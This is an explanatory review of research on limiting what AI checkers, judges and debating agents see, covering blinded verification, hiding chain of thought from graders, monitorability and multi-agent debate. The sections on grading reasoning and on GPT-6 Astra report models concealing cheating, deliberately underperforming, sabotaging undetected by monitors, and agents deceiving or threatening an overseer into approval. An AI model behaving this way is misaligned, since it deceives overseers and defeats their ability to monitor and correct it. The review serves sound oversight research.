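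The wording of the questions can also reveal what the draft claimed. "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" contains the claim it is meant to test, and Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with such questions whether or not the claim was true. On Wikipedia categories, when the draft was hidden, precision was 22% with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. When the draft was visible, precision was 15% with both, as one would expect if the draft had already revealed the claim.

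For biographies, the largest improvement came from a step in which the model saw the draft. After answering the questions separately, the model compared each answer with the draft and marked the contradictions, which raised the score from 63.7% to 71.4%. This comparison requires the draft, so hiding the draft is useful only while the model is answering the questions.

Checking also removes some correct material. For every 100 questions about people, the single-prompt version with the draft hidden removed about 227 wrong names and 21 right ones.

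### Sub-questions in separate contexts

Two months earlier, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) had tested a similar separation for a different purpose. The reasoning a model writes before its answer, called a chain of thought, may not reflect how the model reached that answer. For example, if a user hints at an answer, the model may adopt it and write a justification that never mentions the hint.

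In this method, the model breaks a question into sub-questions. For example, the question of whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore is split into sub-questions about when each band formed. A fresh copy of the model answers each sub-question in a separate context that contains neither the original question nor the other answers. The model can then revise its remaining sub-questions before it answers the original question from the collected results.

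The researchers compared this method with an ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model wrote and answered its sub-questions in one context. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model related to Claude 1.3. In one test, the user's message suggested a wrong answer. In another, they planted a mistake in the reasoning to see whether the final answer changed, which would indicate that the model was using it.

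| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |

Separate contexts lowered accuracy by about 4 points under normal conditions but protected the model when the user was misleading. Whether they are worth using depends on how often users mislead, much as the value of restricting a judge depends on how often speakers deceive. Separate contexts improve accuracy over sub-questions in one context if more than about 19% of questions come with a wrong suggestion, and over a chain of thought if more than about 35% do.

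Separation didn't remove the effect completely, probably because the model still reads the original question when it writes the sub-questions and when it combines the results. It also made no clear difference to a second kind of bias, tested by making "A" the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt. All three methods stayed within 3 points of their usual accuracy on that test, so there was little bias to remove. The results with planted mistakes suggest that splitting a question up matters more than isolating the parts, because using sub-questions in one context accounted for 19 of the 24 points gained over a chain of thought.

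### MARCH: a blinded checker in training

Both of these methods use a model as it is. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, train a model with a blinded checker. The model answers questions from a set of retrieved documents, and the training is meant to stop it misquoting figures that the documents state correctly. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, plays three roles:

1. The Solver reads a question and the documents and writes an answer.
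2. The Proposer reads the Solver's answer. For every important number in it, the Proposer writes a question to which that number is the answer.
3. The Checker reads these questions and the documents, but not the Solver's answer or its numbers. For each question, it finds a number in the documents or replies that it can't answer. It makes several attempts, and the most common result counts.

The whole answer gets a reward of 0 if every number matches and −1 if even one doesn't. Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the reward depends only on whether the Solver and the Checker agree.

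In one training example, the question is about a form of parkinsonism found in Guadeloupe. The Solver states in its answer that 78% of patients have a particular sleep disorder. The Proposer asks what percentage have it, and the Checker must look for the figure in eight research documents.

This rule is strict for answers with many numbers. If each number has a 90% chance of matching, an answer with five numbers passes 59% of the time and an answer with ten passes 35% of the time.

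The Solver and the Checker learn from the same reward, so both benefit when they agree. A misreading they share would earn the full reward, as in peer prediction, where models earn points for matching answers. This is less likely because both roles have the same documents as external evidence.

The researchers trained one version on 9,000 general-knowledge questions and another on 4,721 biomedical ones. A much larger model then judged whether each answer was consistent with its source. The first four tests in the table come from the RAGTruth and FaithBench benchmarks. FACTS Grounding tests whether a source document fully supports the answer.

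| Test | Before training | General version | Biomedical version |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, summaries | 71.3% | 92.7% | 86.7% |
| RAGTruth, text from data | 48.7% | 72.0% | 72.7% |
| RAGTruth, questions | 63.3% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| FaithBench | 37.5% | 52.8% | 56.9% |
| Average of these four | 55.2% | 75.2% | 74.9% |
| FACTS Grounding | 57.1% | 80.1% | 85.2% |

These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Li, Zhang and colleagues saved the model every 20 training steps and reported the saved version with the best average across their evaluation benchmarks. The paper also reports lower scores elsewhere for what appears to be the same training. On writing text from data, the biomedical version scores 58.7% there instead of 72.7%, and the untrained model scores 28.7% instead of 48.7%. But on FACTS Grounding, even the biomedical version's lower score of 81.5% is far above the untrained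 model's 57.1%.

### No test of the blinding alone

Li, Zhang and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time to find out which parts matter. The table gives average scores on seven tests, three of which require combining facts from several documents. The untrained model averaged 39.8%.

| What changes | Original method | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty (general version) | One mismatch fails the whole answer: 61.3% | Penalty in proportion to mismatches: 55.5% |
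| Reward scale (biomedical version) | −1 for failure, 0 for success: 59.1% | 0 for failure, 1 for success: 50.4% |
| Roles that learn (general version) | Solver and Checker: 61.3% | Solver only: 59.0% |

They also repeated the training with another base model, Qwen3-8B, which gained about 11 points. But none of these comparisons tests a Checker that sees the Solver's answer with everything else unchanged. The improvement could therefore come mostly from rewarding the model for matching its documents, and a checker that saw both the documents and the answer might have achieved much of it. The best evidence for hiding the answer remains the small differences in the 2023 Chain-of-Verification experiments.

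The reward scale result is another reason for caution. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change which answers are better, but it lowered the average by almost 9 points. Li, Zhang and colleagues think penalties give a stronger signal when successes are rare early in training. Whatever the cause, the method is sensitive to details unrelated to what the Checker sees, so a test of the blinding would need several training runs.

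### Reviewers in agent systems

Developers now build similar checks into agents that work on long tasks. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes an agent system with a "Statement Review" that compares important claims with their sources, with calculations and with the history of the files behind them. The paper cites Chain-of-Verification as a related approach.

*Solver Agent* (Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno, 2026) describes a system for calculations in theoretical physics that more explicitly limits what a reviewer can see. The main model records every assumption, calculation and conclusion in a ledger and lists the earlier entries each new one depends on. It can send a step it rates as pivotal to a separate model. This reviewer sees only the step and the entries it depends on, and tries to derive the result by another route. A second reviewer reads the whole ledger before the system releases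 an answer.

The first reviewer is only partly blinded, since it sees the claim but not the rest of the argument. A step that relies on an unlisted assumption should therefore look unsupported, so the restriction tests whether the record is complete as well as whether the result is right. But the main model selects the steps the first reviewer sees, and it may fail to identify the one where it went wrong. The authors report no comparison with a reviewer that sees everything, and they concede that a review can miss a mistake just as the original derivation did.

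*Think Through a Bottleneck* (Zhu, 2026) reports a controlled comparison for a related kind of isolation. Its method, Hourglass, was tested on the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The model first describes how to read the grids, then states a rule, and then writes a program that applies it. If the program fails on the examples, another stage revises the rule and rewrites the program. Each stage starts in a fresh context with the examples and the results it needs from earlier stages, but not the working notes behind those results.

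Zhu compared this with a version in which the model wrote the same descriptions and rules but did everything in one context. The baseline was a standard method in which the model just kept revising its program. The scores are from a single run.

| Method | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Standard revision | 51.9% | 54.4% |
| Written rule, one context | 41.5% | 31.6% |
| Written rule, isolated stages | 60.6% | 62.4% |

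When the model had to write down a rule, isolating the stages instead of using a shared context added 19 points for one model and 31 for the other. Much of that gap exists because writing the rule in a shared context led to worse results than standard revision. Isolated stages beat standard revision by only 8 or 9 points and used two to three times as much text.

The experiment shows that a model can benefit from no longer seeing its earlier notes. It doesn't test a blinded checker, because the stage that revises the program can read the program. The benefit also depends on the task. On puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, GPT-5.5 scored 58.3% when it was given only the question and 46.5% with isolated stages. Zhu suggests that putting a linguistic rule into words discards details that the model needs.

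### Questions without enough context

A blinded checker knows only what the question tells it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that their model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense on their own, and then asked them again without adding what was missing. Adding context helps, but adding too much reveals the answer. The instructions for the Proposer in MARCH illustrate the first problem with an answer stating that 50 people will take the bar exam in Beijing in 2025. The third question below adds the opposite problem:

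| Question | What the checker can do with it |
|---|---|
| How many people will take the bar exam in 2025? | Find the figure for another city and reject a correct answer |
| How many people will take the bar exam in Beijing in 2025? | Look up the right figure |
| Will 50 people take the bar exam in Beijing in 2025? | Agree with the number in the question |

A checking question can also fail to test the claim it is meant to check. Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate their comparison step with a draft that mentions the American annexation of Texas in 1845. The checking question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the answer is 1836. The comparison step is supposed to report a contradiction, but both dates are correct because they belong to different events. A checker that could read the draft might detect that the question was about a different event.

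### Claims that never become questions

The Proposer in MARCH generates questions only about numbers. In the Guadeloupe example, the Solver lists seven features of the disease, and the Proposer's five questions cover only three of them. None checks whether the patients fail to respond to levodopa, a standard drug for Parkinson's disease, or whether the disease is linked to eating soursop, a tropical fruit. The Solver could be wrong about both and still receive the full reward.

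The answer could also leave out an important symptom. A critic who reads the original question alongside the answer may notice the gap, but a checker can't find it using only questions drawn from the answer.

Training can make this worse, because a model that states fewer checkable facts has fewer chances to fail. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that the average number of questions fell during training, and fell faster when the Checker was learning too. An instruction to write at least three questions largely stopped the decline, but it doesn't make the questions important or difficult, or stop the Solver from being vague about anything the questions don't cover.

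### Mistakes that the copies share

Hiding the answer doesn't help with mistakes that copies of one model share. Suppose the checkers in the earlier example, each wrong on 20% of questions, are copies of one model, and half of their errors come from questions that every copy gets wrong. Both are then wrong on that 10% of questions. On the remaining 90%, each errs independently about 11% of the time, so both are wrong on about another 1% of all questions. The total is about 11%, almost as many as when one checker copied the other on half of the questions.

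Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that what the model knows limits how well their method can work. Asking a model again in a new context can't recover a fact it never learned. Their best version scored higher on biographies than PerplexityAI, which could search for information (71.4% against 61.6%), but PerplexityAI did better on very rare facts.

Outside evidence can help with such facts. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a version of Chain-of-Verification that answers its verification questions from retrieved documents. If its confidence in an answer is low, it retrieves more documents and tries again, and it flags any claim it can't verify so that the user can decide. MARCH also relies on documents, but its Solver and Checker read the same ones. If a document contains a wrong figure,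 both can repeat it, and the answer passes.

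## Hiding a model's reasoning from its judge

A blinded checker never sees the answer it checks. Another restriction is to show the judge the answer but hide the chain of thought that led to it. The judge may then miss mistakes or bad intentions that appear only in the chain of thought. But if the judge can read the model's reasoning, the model may learn to write whatever the judge likes.

### When watching an expert makes him conform

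Economists have studied a similar problem with human experts. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) examines when an employer is better off not watching an expert she has hired. In the model, seeing how the expert's decisions turn out helps her, but seeing the decisions themselves can hurt her.

Prat's numerical example can be applied to a fund manager who chooses between shares and bonds, which are equally likely to do better in the coming year. Half of all managers are able. They always recognise when shares will do better, but when bonds will do better, their analysis is no more reliable than a coin toss. The other managers' analysis is always a coin toss. No manager knows which type he is, and each wants the investor to think he is able.

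Suppose the investor sees what the manager bought and assumes that he followed his analysis. She starts with a 50% estimate that he is able and revises it once she knows how the year went:

| He bought | What did better | Her estimate that he is able |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Shares | 67% |
| Shares | Bonds | 50% |
| Bonds | Shares | 0% |
| Bonds | Bonds | 50% |

Buying shares never makes a manager look worse than buying bonds, and in a good year for shares it makes him look much better. He therefore buys shares even when his analysis favours bonds. Every manager buys shares for this reason, so they are all right half the time and the investor learns nothing about which managers are skilled.

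If she sees only whether he chose correctly, buying shares no longer impresses her, so his best plan is to follow his analysis. Managers are then right 62.5% of the time (75% for able ones and 50% for the rest). A correct choice also raises her estimate of the probability that he is an able manager to 60%.

She has to commit in advance to not looking, because once the manager has chosen, she would always learn more about him by looking. Prat finds that looking would be most informative in exactly the cases where she should have promised not to look.

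Watching does no harm if the expert's skill is more balanced. If able managers also recognised at least 75% of good years for bonds, managers would follow their analysis even when the investor was watching, and she would do better to watch. Managers are also more tempted to conform when she can't see the results, because only the fear of being visibly wrong deters them.

Prat's real-world evidence is limited. He cites a finding that American pension funds earned less on shares than mutual funds did, although pension fund investors question managers about their strategy and mutual fund investors mostly look at returns. Conformity is only one possible explanation for the lower returns.

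A grader that scores a model's reasoning is roughly like the investor who sees what the manager bought. The comparison is loose, because Prat's expert explains nothing and his investor eventually learns whether the expert was right. In scalable oversight, the judge often can't learn whether the model was right. By Prat's argument, this makes conformity more tempting, so the case for hiding the reasoning is stronger where oversight is hardest.

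### Reasoning that persuades without being right

A long, orderly chain of thought can make a wrong answer look carefully reasoned. Reading it does no harm to a judge who can follow every step, but a weaker judge may trust the answer because the reasoning looks careful. Khan and colleagues' model judge, for example, did better when it saw only the debaters' quotes.

A direct test would show judges the same answers with and without the reasoning behind them. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, ran a controlled experiment on a related question, which is whether one model can talk another into approving something it should reject. The overseer was a language model that had to check a request against a reference document. There were three kinds of request:

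- a business proposal that the overseer checked against a data protection policy
- computer code with a security flaw
- a research report that was supposed to follow a plan registered in advance

Every request contained grounds for rejection. In some runs, the researchers instructed the model making the request to persuade, deceive or threaten the overseer, and in others they didn't. The two models could exchange up to eight messages. On average, the instruction to persuade raised the approval rate by 19 percentage points, the one to deceive by 31, and the one to threaten by 6. The instruction to persuade significantly raised approval in 29 of the 50 combinations of models and tasks, and significantly lowered it in one.

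Some of this increase may come from the model asking again, because a model with the instruction could carry on after a rejection, while a run without it ended at the overseer's first decision. The messages were also addressed to the overseer, unlike most chains of thought. The experiment shows that text can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can look up the rules, but not that reasoning has this effect when the model isn't trying to persuade anyone.

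### Training on what a grader reads

The other argument for hiding reasoning is that grading it during training can teach a model to conceal cheating. If the grader that sets a model's reward also reads the chain of thought and penalizes any sign of cheating, the model can raise its score by cheating less or by mentioning it less, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer trains a model in this way with the following results:

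| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the model cheats | 10% | 8% |
| Cheating that the reasoning mentions | 80% | 10% |
| Tasks with cheating that a reader can see | 8% | 0.8% |
| Tasks with cheating that a reader can't see | 2% | 7.2% |

Cheating has fallen by a fifth, but to someone reading the reasoning it seems to have fallen by nine-tenths. The developer has also lost most of the evidence that would have revealed the remaining cheating.

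Researchers at OpenAI showed in 2025 that a model that loses reward for incriminating thoughts can stop writing them down and continue to misbehave. Since then, OpenAI's policy has been not to grade chains of thought directly when it trains reasoning models.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the safety documentation that OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful for monitoring. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't restrict what a judge may read once a model is in use.

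The drawback of this restriction is that if a model cheats in a way that only its reasoning reveals, a grader that can't see the reasoning gives it full marks, and training reinforces the cheating. This can happen even if someone else at the company has read the model's plan to cheat.

### What a reader can learn from the reasoning

When a program passes all its tests, it may work, or the model may have found a way to pass them without solving the problem. The output can look the same in both cases, but the chain of thought sometimes shows which one happened. It can also show that the model reached a correct answer through a lucky mistake, or that it misunderstood what the user wanted.

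OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitors were far more effective when they read the reasoning than when they saw only outputs, across 13 evaluations in 24 test environments.

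Signs of cheating in a model's reasoning are strong evidence that it cheated, but their absence is reassuring only if a cheating model's reasoning would usually contain them. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of tasks, and a monitor never raises a false alarm. If the reasoning reveals 90% of the cheating, finding no signs lowers the probability that the model cheated on a given task from 1% to about 0.1%. If it reveals half, the probability falls only to about 0.5%.

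A model's reasoning may not reveal much, because it need not reflect how the model reached its answer. In March 2026, though, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor.

### The drop in GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that OpenAI's internal monitors missed.

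OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade its monitors. It found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and suggests that the risk may therefore be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard tests, without instructed evasion, according to a passage from its system card (the technical report on the model's risks) quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

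OpenAI considers Astra safer than Sol in other respects. In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of Codex, its coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. But Astra is also less monitorable, so if the flags depended on what the model wrote in its reasoning, some of the improvement could reflect misbehaviour that had become harder to see. This is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, since OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra, but a company that relies on reading the reasoning can't easily tell how much of it is real.

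OpenAI could not fully explain the decline. Tomek Korbak, who works on the problem there, wrote that the company was still investigating the cause and trying to reverse the trend. He was "deeply worried", according to The Stack, because chain-of-thought monitoring is a core part of OpenAI's safety strategy and has "no good substitute now".

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since proposed that developers agree on capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing one. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that this gets harder as capability grows.

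### A reader who gives no rewards

The two arguments for hiding a model's reasoning depend on how the judge's verdict is used. The reasoning may sway the judge even if the verdict only decides whether to accept one answer. If the verdict is used to reward the model, the model can also learn to write reasoning that sways the judge.

A developer can therefore split oversight between a grader and a monitor. The grader sees only the answer, the actions and the evidence, and sets the reward. The monitor also reads the chain of thought but gives no reward. The model then gets no direct reward for reasoning that looks good, and the developer can still see its reasoning. In Prat's example, the monitor would be someone who watches the fund manager but has no say over his reputation.

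NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes OpenAI's monitoring system, in which a reviewer model checks an agent's recent conversations, reasoning and tool use for signs of deception or unauthorised actions. In frontier reinforcement learning runs, the reviewer does this at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. If it flags something, an investigating agent reads more of the record and reconstructs what happened.

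Some ways of acting on a monitor's findings are safer than others. Suppose a monitor detects from a model's reasoning that the model is passing a test by exploiting a fault in it. If the developer repairs the test, the model can no longer gain reward by exploiting the fault, whatever it writes. If the developer instead lowers the reward for that piece of reasoning, the monitor is now being used to grade the reasoning. OpenAI's guidelines include several of the safer responses, such as cleaning up training tasks and pausing a run when a monitor raises an alarm.

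A grader may still need an explanation to judge a difficult answer. The model can include one in its answer, separate from the chain of thought. Training may then make the explanation more persuasive than accurate, but the monitor can compare it with the chain of thought.

The arrangement also means keeping a record that contains much more than the judge needs to reach a verdict, including private information from users. As with the debate transcripts that Holland and colleagues analyse, later readers can learn from it about matters the judge never had to decide.

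### How the separation can fail

The software that hides a model's reasoning from its grader can have bugs. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes several cases. One error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The same error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a smaller number of chains of thought in Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.

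OpenAI made similar mistakes. It discovered through a new automated system that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

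These accidents suggest that limited exposure doesn't ruin the reasoning as evidence. We can learn less from them about a grader that reads every chain of thought and is supposed to score it. A grader that sees the reasoning by accident may also give it little weight, in which case the model has little to gain by changing it.

Rewards can affect the reasoning even if the grader never sees it. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever reasoning came before a rewarded answer. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* examines this with a puzzle in which a model has to work out whether an object would set off a detector. The researchers penalised the word "detector" only in the final output, then checked whether it also became rarer in the reasoning. If training on the output also changes the reasoning, a model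 that learns not to mention something to users may also stop mentioning it in the reasoning a monitor reads.

Developers can also put pressure on the reasoning without meaning to. If a company trains eight versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alarms from its monitor, it has selected partly for reasoning that looks clean. One choice among eight carries only 3 bits of information, so this pressure is weak compared with a reward for each of a million answers. The pressure grows if the company keeps adjusting the training until the alarms stop, especially if nobody checks whether the behaviour that triggered them has stopped too.

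A model may also change what it writes because it knows about the monitor, even if the monitor has never affected its reward. In March 2026, OpenAI warned that models able to do this could look safer in evaluations than they are. Keeping the grader and the monitor separate removes one reason for a model to learn this behaviour, but doesn't remove its ability to do it.

Finally, the monitor can read only reasoning that the model puts into words. Fortune (2026) describes a report that Astra uses a more efficient design that does part of its reasoning outside natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues called the report alarmist and said that the company had limited its use of the design. If a model did most of its reasoning this way, a monitor would have little to read, even if the developer had carefully kept the written reasoning from the grader.

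OpenAI concludes from its results with Astra that developers need ways to audit a model that don't depend on its chain of thought. Its monitoring system already includes one, a set of simple classifiers that look for warning signs in the model's internal activity. For now, these classifiers only screen activity before the reviewer model reads it, and OpenAI doesn't use them on frontier training runs because they are too sensitive.

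## Limiting what agents see in group discussions

"Debate" also refers to a different practice, which researchers call multi-agent debate. Several equal models answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. There is no judge, no agent has to defend an assigned answer, and no agent gains by winning. Every agent both speaks and votes, so a message that informs the group can also influence the vote.

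Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the procedure in 2023, and later work such as *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) follows it closely:

1. Each agent answers the question on its own.
2. Each agent gets the question again, together with the other agents' latest solutions, and writes a new answer. All the agents do this at the same time.
3. The agents repeat the second step for a set number of rounds.
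4. The most common final answer wins.

The agents are often copies of one model, and their first answers differ only because the model's output is partly random. The discussion is meant to help an agent that has made a mistake fix it after seeing another agent's correct reasoning.

### How discussion can spoil a vote

If five agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. Discussion can undo this advantage, as it can with panels of judges.

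In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) describe the process with a simple model. Each agent keeps a tally for each possible answer and picks an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total. An agent that starts with 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one is right 60% of the time. After each round, it adds one to the matching tally for every answer it read in that round, including its own. If four of the five answers were right, the tally becomes 7 to 3 and the agent is now right 70% of the time. If only one was right, the tally becomes 4 to 6 and the agent is right 40% of the time.

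On average three of the five answers are right, which leaves the agent at 60%. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value stays the same from round to round. But the agents have now all read the same five answers, so they tend to be wrong together. In this example, a vote after one round of discussion is right only 66.7% of the time.

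The model leaves out arguments, but if correct reasoning persuades agents more than faulty reasoning does, discussion should beat a vote. Choi and colleagues tested this with five copies of a small language model on seven sets of questions, covering arithmetic, school maths, medicine, logic, common sense and people's preferences between chatbot replies. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
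|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Everyone reads everyone, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Everyone reads everyone, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Each agent reads only some others, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Each agent reads only some others, 5 rounds | 71.6% | 67.5% |

Voting had the best average score for both models, and longer discussions did worse than short ones. Much of the gap comes from simple arithmetic, where Qwen scored 99% with a vote and 76% after two rounds of full discussion. Discussion made little difference on most of the other six sets. Across those six, Qwen averaged 73.2% with a vote and 73.4% with discussion, while Llama did about 2.5 points better with a vote.

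### Conformity among agents

One explanation is that agents give way to the majority. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which weak models corrected only 3.6% of the biases in their positions during debates. The paper describes a dilemma for designers, because an exchange that exposes errors can also silence the only agent that is right. Carro and colleagues saw this happen in their panels of similar judges.

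Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, studied the effect in isolation. They gave a single agent two to five prepared solutions to a school maths problem and varied how many were correct. Extra solutions made the agent more likely to answer correctly when most of the solutions were correct, and far less likely when most were wrong. They used only three problems, with 100 runs for each condition, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

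They also found that agents hardly ever change their answer once they all agree. An early shared mistake therefore tends to persist no matter how many rounds follow.

### Sparse networks

The restriction that researchers have tested most is to let each agent read only some of the others. If a group has |V| agents and |E| pairs that can read each other, its density is

D = 2|E| / (|V|(|V| − 1)).

Six agents form 15 pairs, so a group in which every agent reads every other agent has 15 links and a density of 1. If the agents are arranged in a ring and each reads only its two neighbours, there are 6 links and the density is 0.4.

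Li, Du and colleagues compared these arrangements using GPT-3.5 for most tasks and GPT-4o for problems with images. The table's last two rows concern which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Savings are in input tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and developers pay for.

| Task | Vote without discussion | Everyone reads everyone | Ring | Input tokens saved by the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
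| Algebra | 60.0% | 64.0% | 66.0% | 41.5% |
| School maths | 80.0% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 43.6% |
| Maths with images | 53.0% | 58.2% | 59.4% | 33.1% |
| More helpful reply | 57.0% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| Less harmful reply | 67.0% | 67.5% | 68.5% | 53.3% |

The savings are large because each agent reads two solutions instead of five. The gains in accuracy are at most 2 points on tests of 100 questions, or about two questions. Accuracy also didn't rise steadily as the network became sparser. On algebra it went from 64% to 67.5%, then 63%, then 66%. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, sparse discussion scored between half a point lower and about one point higher than full discussion. A sparse network is therefore a good way to save money, but the evidence that it improves answers is weak.

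The two studies disagree about whether discussion beats a vote. One possible reason is that Li, Du and colleagues reduced the randomness of the models' output on the text-based maths problems. If they did the same for the vote, the answers being voted on would have been more similar, which makes a vote less useful.

Later methods use more complex ways to choose the links, for example by learning which agents are worth reading. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this improves accuracy. They had eight copies of GPT-4o-mini discuss questions from five benchmarks for 14 rounds, with each agent reading two others. Accuracy was 76.3% with either a fixed ring or learned links, and 76.9% when each agent read two others chosen at random in every round.

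Stopping early had a much larger effect on token use. With random links and only three rounds, agents scored 77.3% and used about 12,000 tokens per question instead of 57,000. With the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna, stopping at round three saved about three-quarters of the tokens, and accuracy was slightly higher on all three benchmarks tested. GPT-4.1 was an exception, with accuracy on school maths falling from 96.0% to 91.3%. Wang and colleagues didn't test a group in which every agent reads all the others, so their results bear on how to run a sparse discussion with fewer tokens, but not on whether it is more accurate than a full one.

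### Hiding names, doubtful messages and reasoning

Another restriction removes the labels that show who wrote each answer. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proposes this because an agent may give too much weight to an answer just because it is a peer's or its own. Without labels, the agent can't tell its own answer from a peer's and has to weigh them equally. The paper's Identity Bias Coefficient measures how strongly an agent follows its peers rather than itself. Across several models and benchmarks, deference to peers was far more common than stubbornness.

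Hiding names is easy and removes no evidence about the question. But giving every agent's answer equal weight is right only if the agents are equally reliable. In one of Li, Du and colleagues' tests, a group of five weaker agents and one stronger one scored 67.0% when all the weaker agents could read the stronger agent's output, and 65.8% when only one could. If a label reveals which agent is stronger, hiding it removes useful information.

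A designer can also delete doubtful messages before the next round, so that agents don't build on them. Whether this helps depends on who decides which messages are doubtful. If 60% of the messages are right, and a filter deletes 60% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones, then 75% of the remaining messages are right. But on a hard question, only 20% of the messages might be right, and the filter might share the group's misconception and delete 60% of the right messages and 20% of the wrong ones. Then only 11% of the remaining messages would be right. A filter made from another copy of the same model is most likely to fail in this way on the questions where the group most needs help.

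A stricter rule lets agents share their answers but not their reasoning. Choi and colleagues' tally model describes this case, since its agents learn only how many others chose each answer. The rule prevents fluent but faulty arguments from spreading. It also prevents agents from showing one another their mistakes, so by the model's logic a designer might as well skip the discussion and count the first answers.

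### When each agent knows something different

All of these experiments gave every agent the same question and the same evidence. In many real teams, one member reads the network logs, another the hardware sensors and a third the error reports. Psychologists have studied such groups since the 1980s with the hidden-profile task. In this task, the facts everyone knows point to a wrong answer, but the separate facts that individual members hold reveal the right one when combined.

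Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, use this example. Four agents must choose where people should go in an emergency. They can cross a bridge to West City, take a tunnel to East Town, or go up to North Hill by a driveway or on foot. All four agents know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy and a mudslide on its walking trails. Each agent also knows one more fact:

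| Agent | What only this agent knows | What it means together with another fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge | With agent 2's fact, the bridge is about to flood |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute | |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel | With agent 4's fact, the tunnel is blocked |
| 4 | A large fire has stopped the supply truck | |

North Hill is the right choice because the driveway is still open. But no agent can work this out alone, and no single fact looks alarming. The agents also don't know that the others have different information. Voting without discussion did very well when agents shared the same evidence, but here it would lead them to confidently pick the wrong town.

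Li, Naito and Shirado built HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks, and tested 15 models on it. After discussion, groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in groups, at 67.1%. On three of the tasks, human groups also did worse than people who had all the facts. The groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for the fully informed people.

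The models tested are now at least a generation old, and the researchers kept generated tasks only if GPT-4.1 did well with all the facts and badly with only its own share. That selection guarantees a gap between the two conditions before the discussion starts, but it doesn't explain why the gap remains after the agents have had the chance to tell one another everything.

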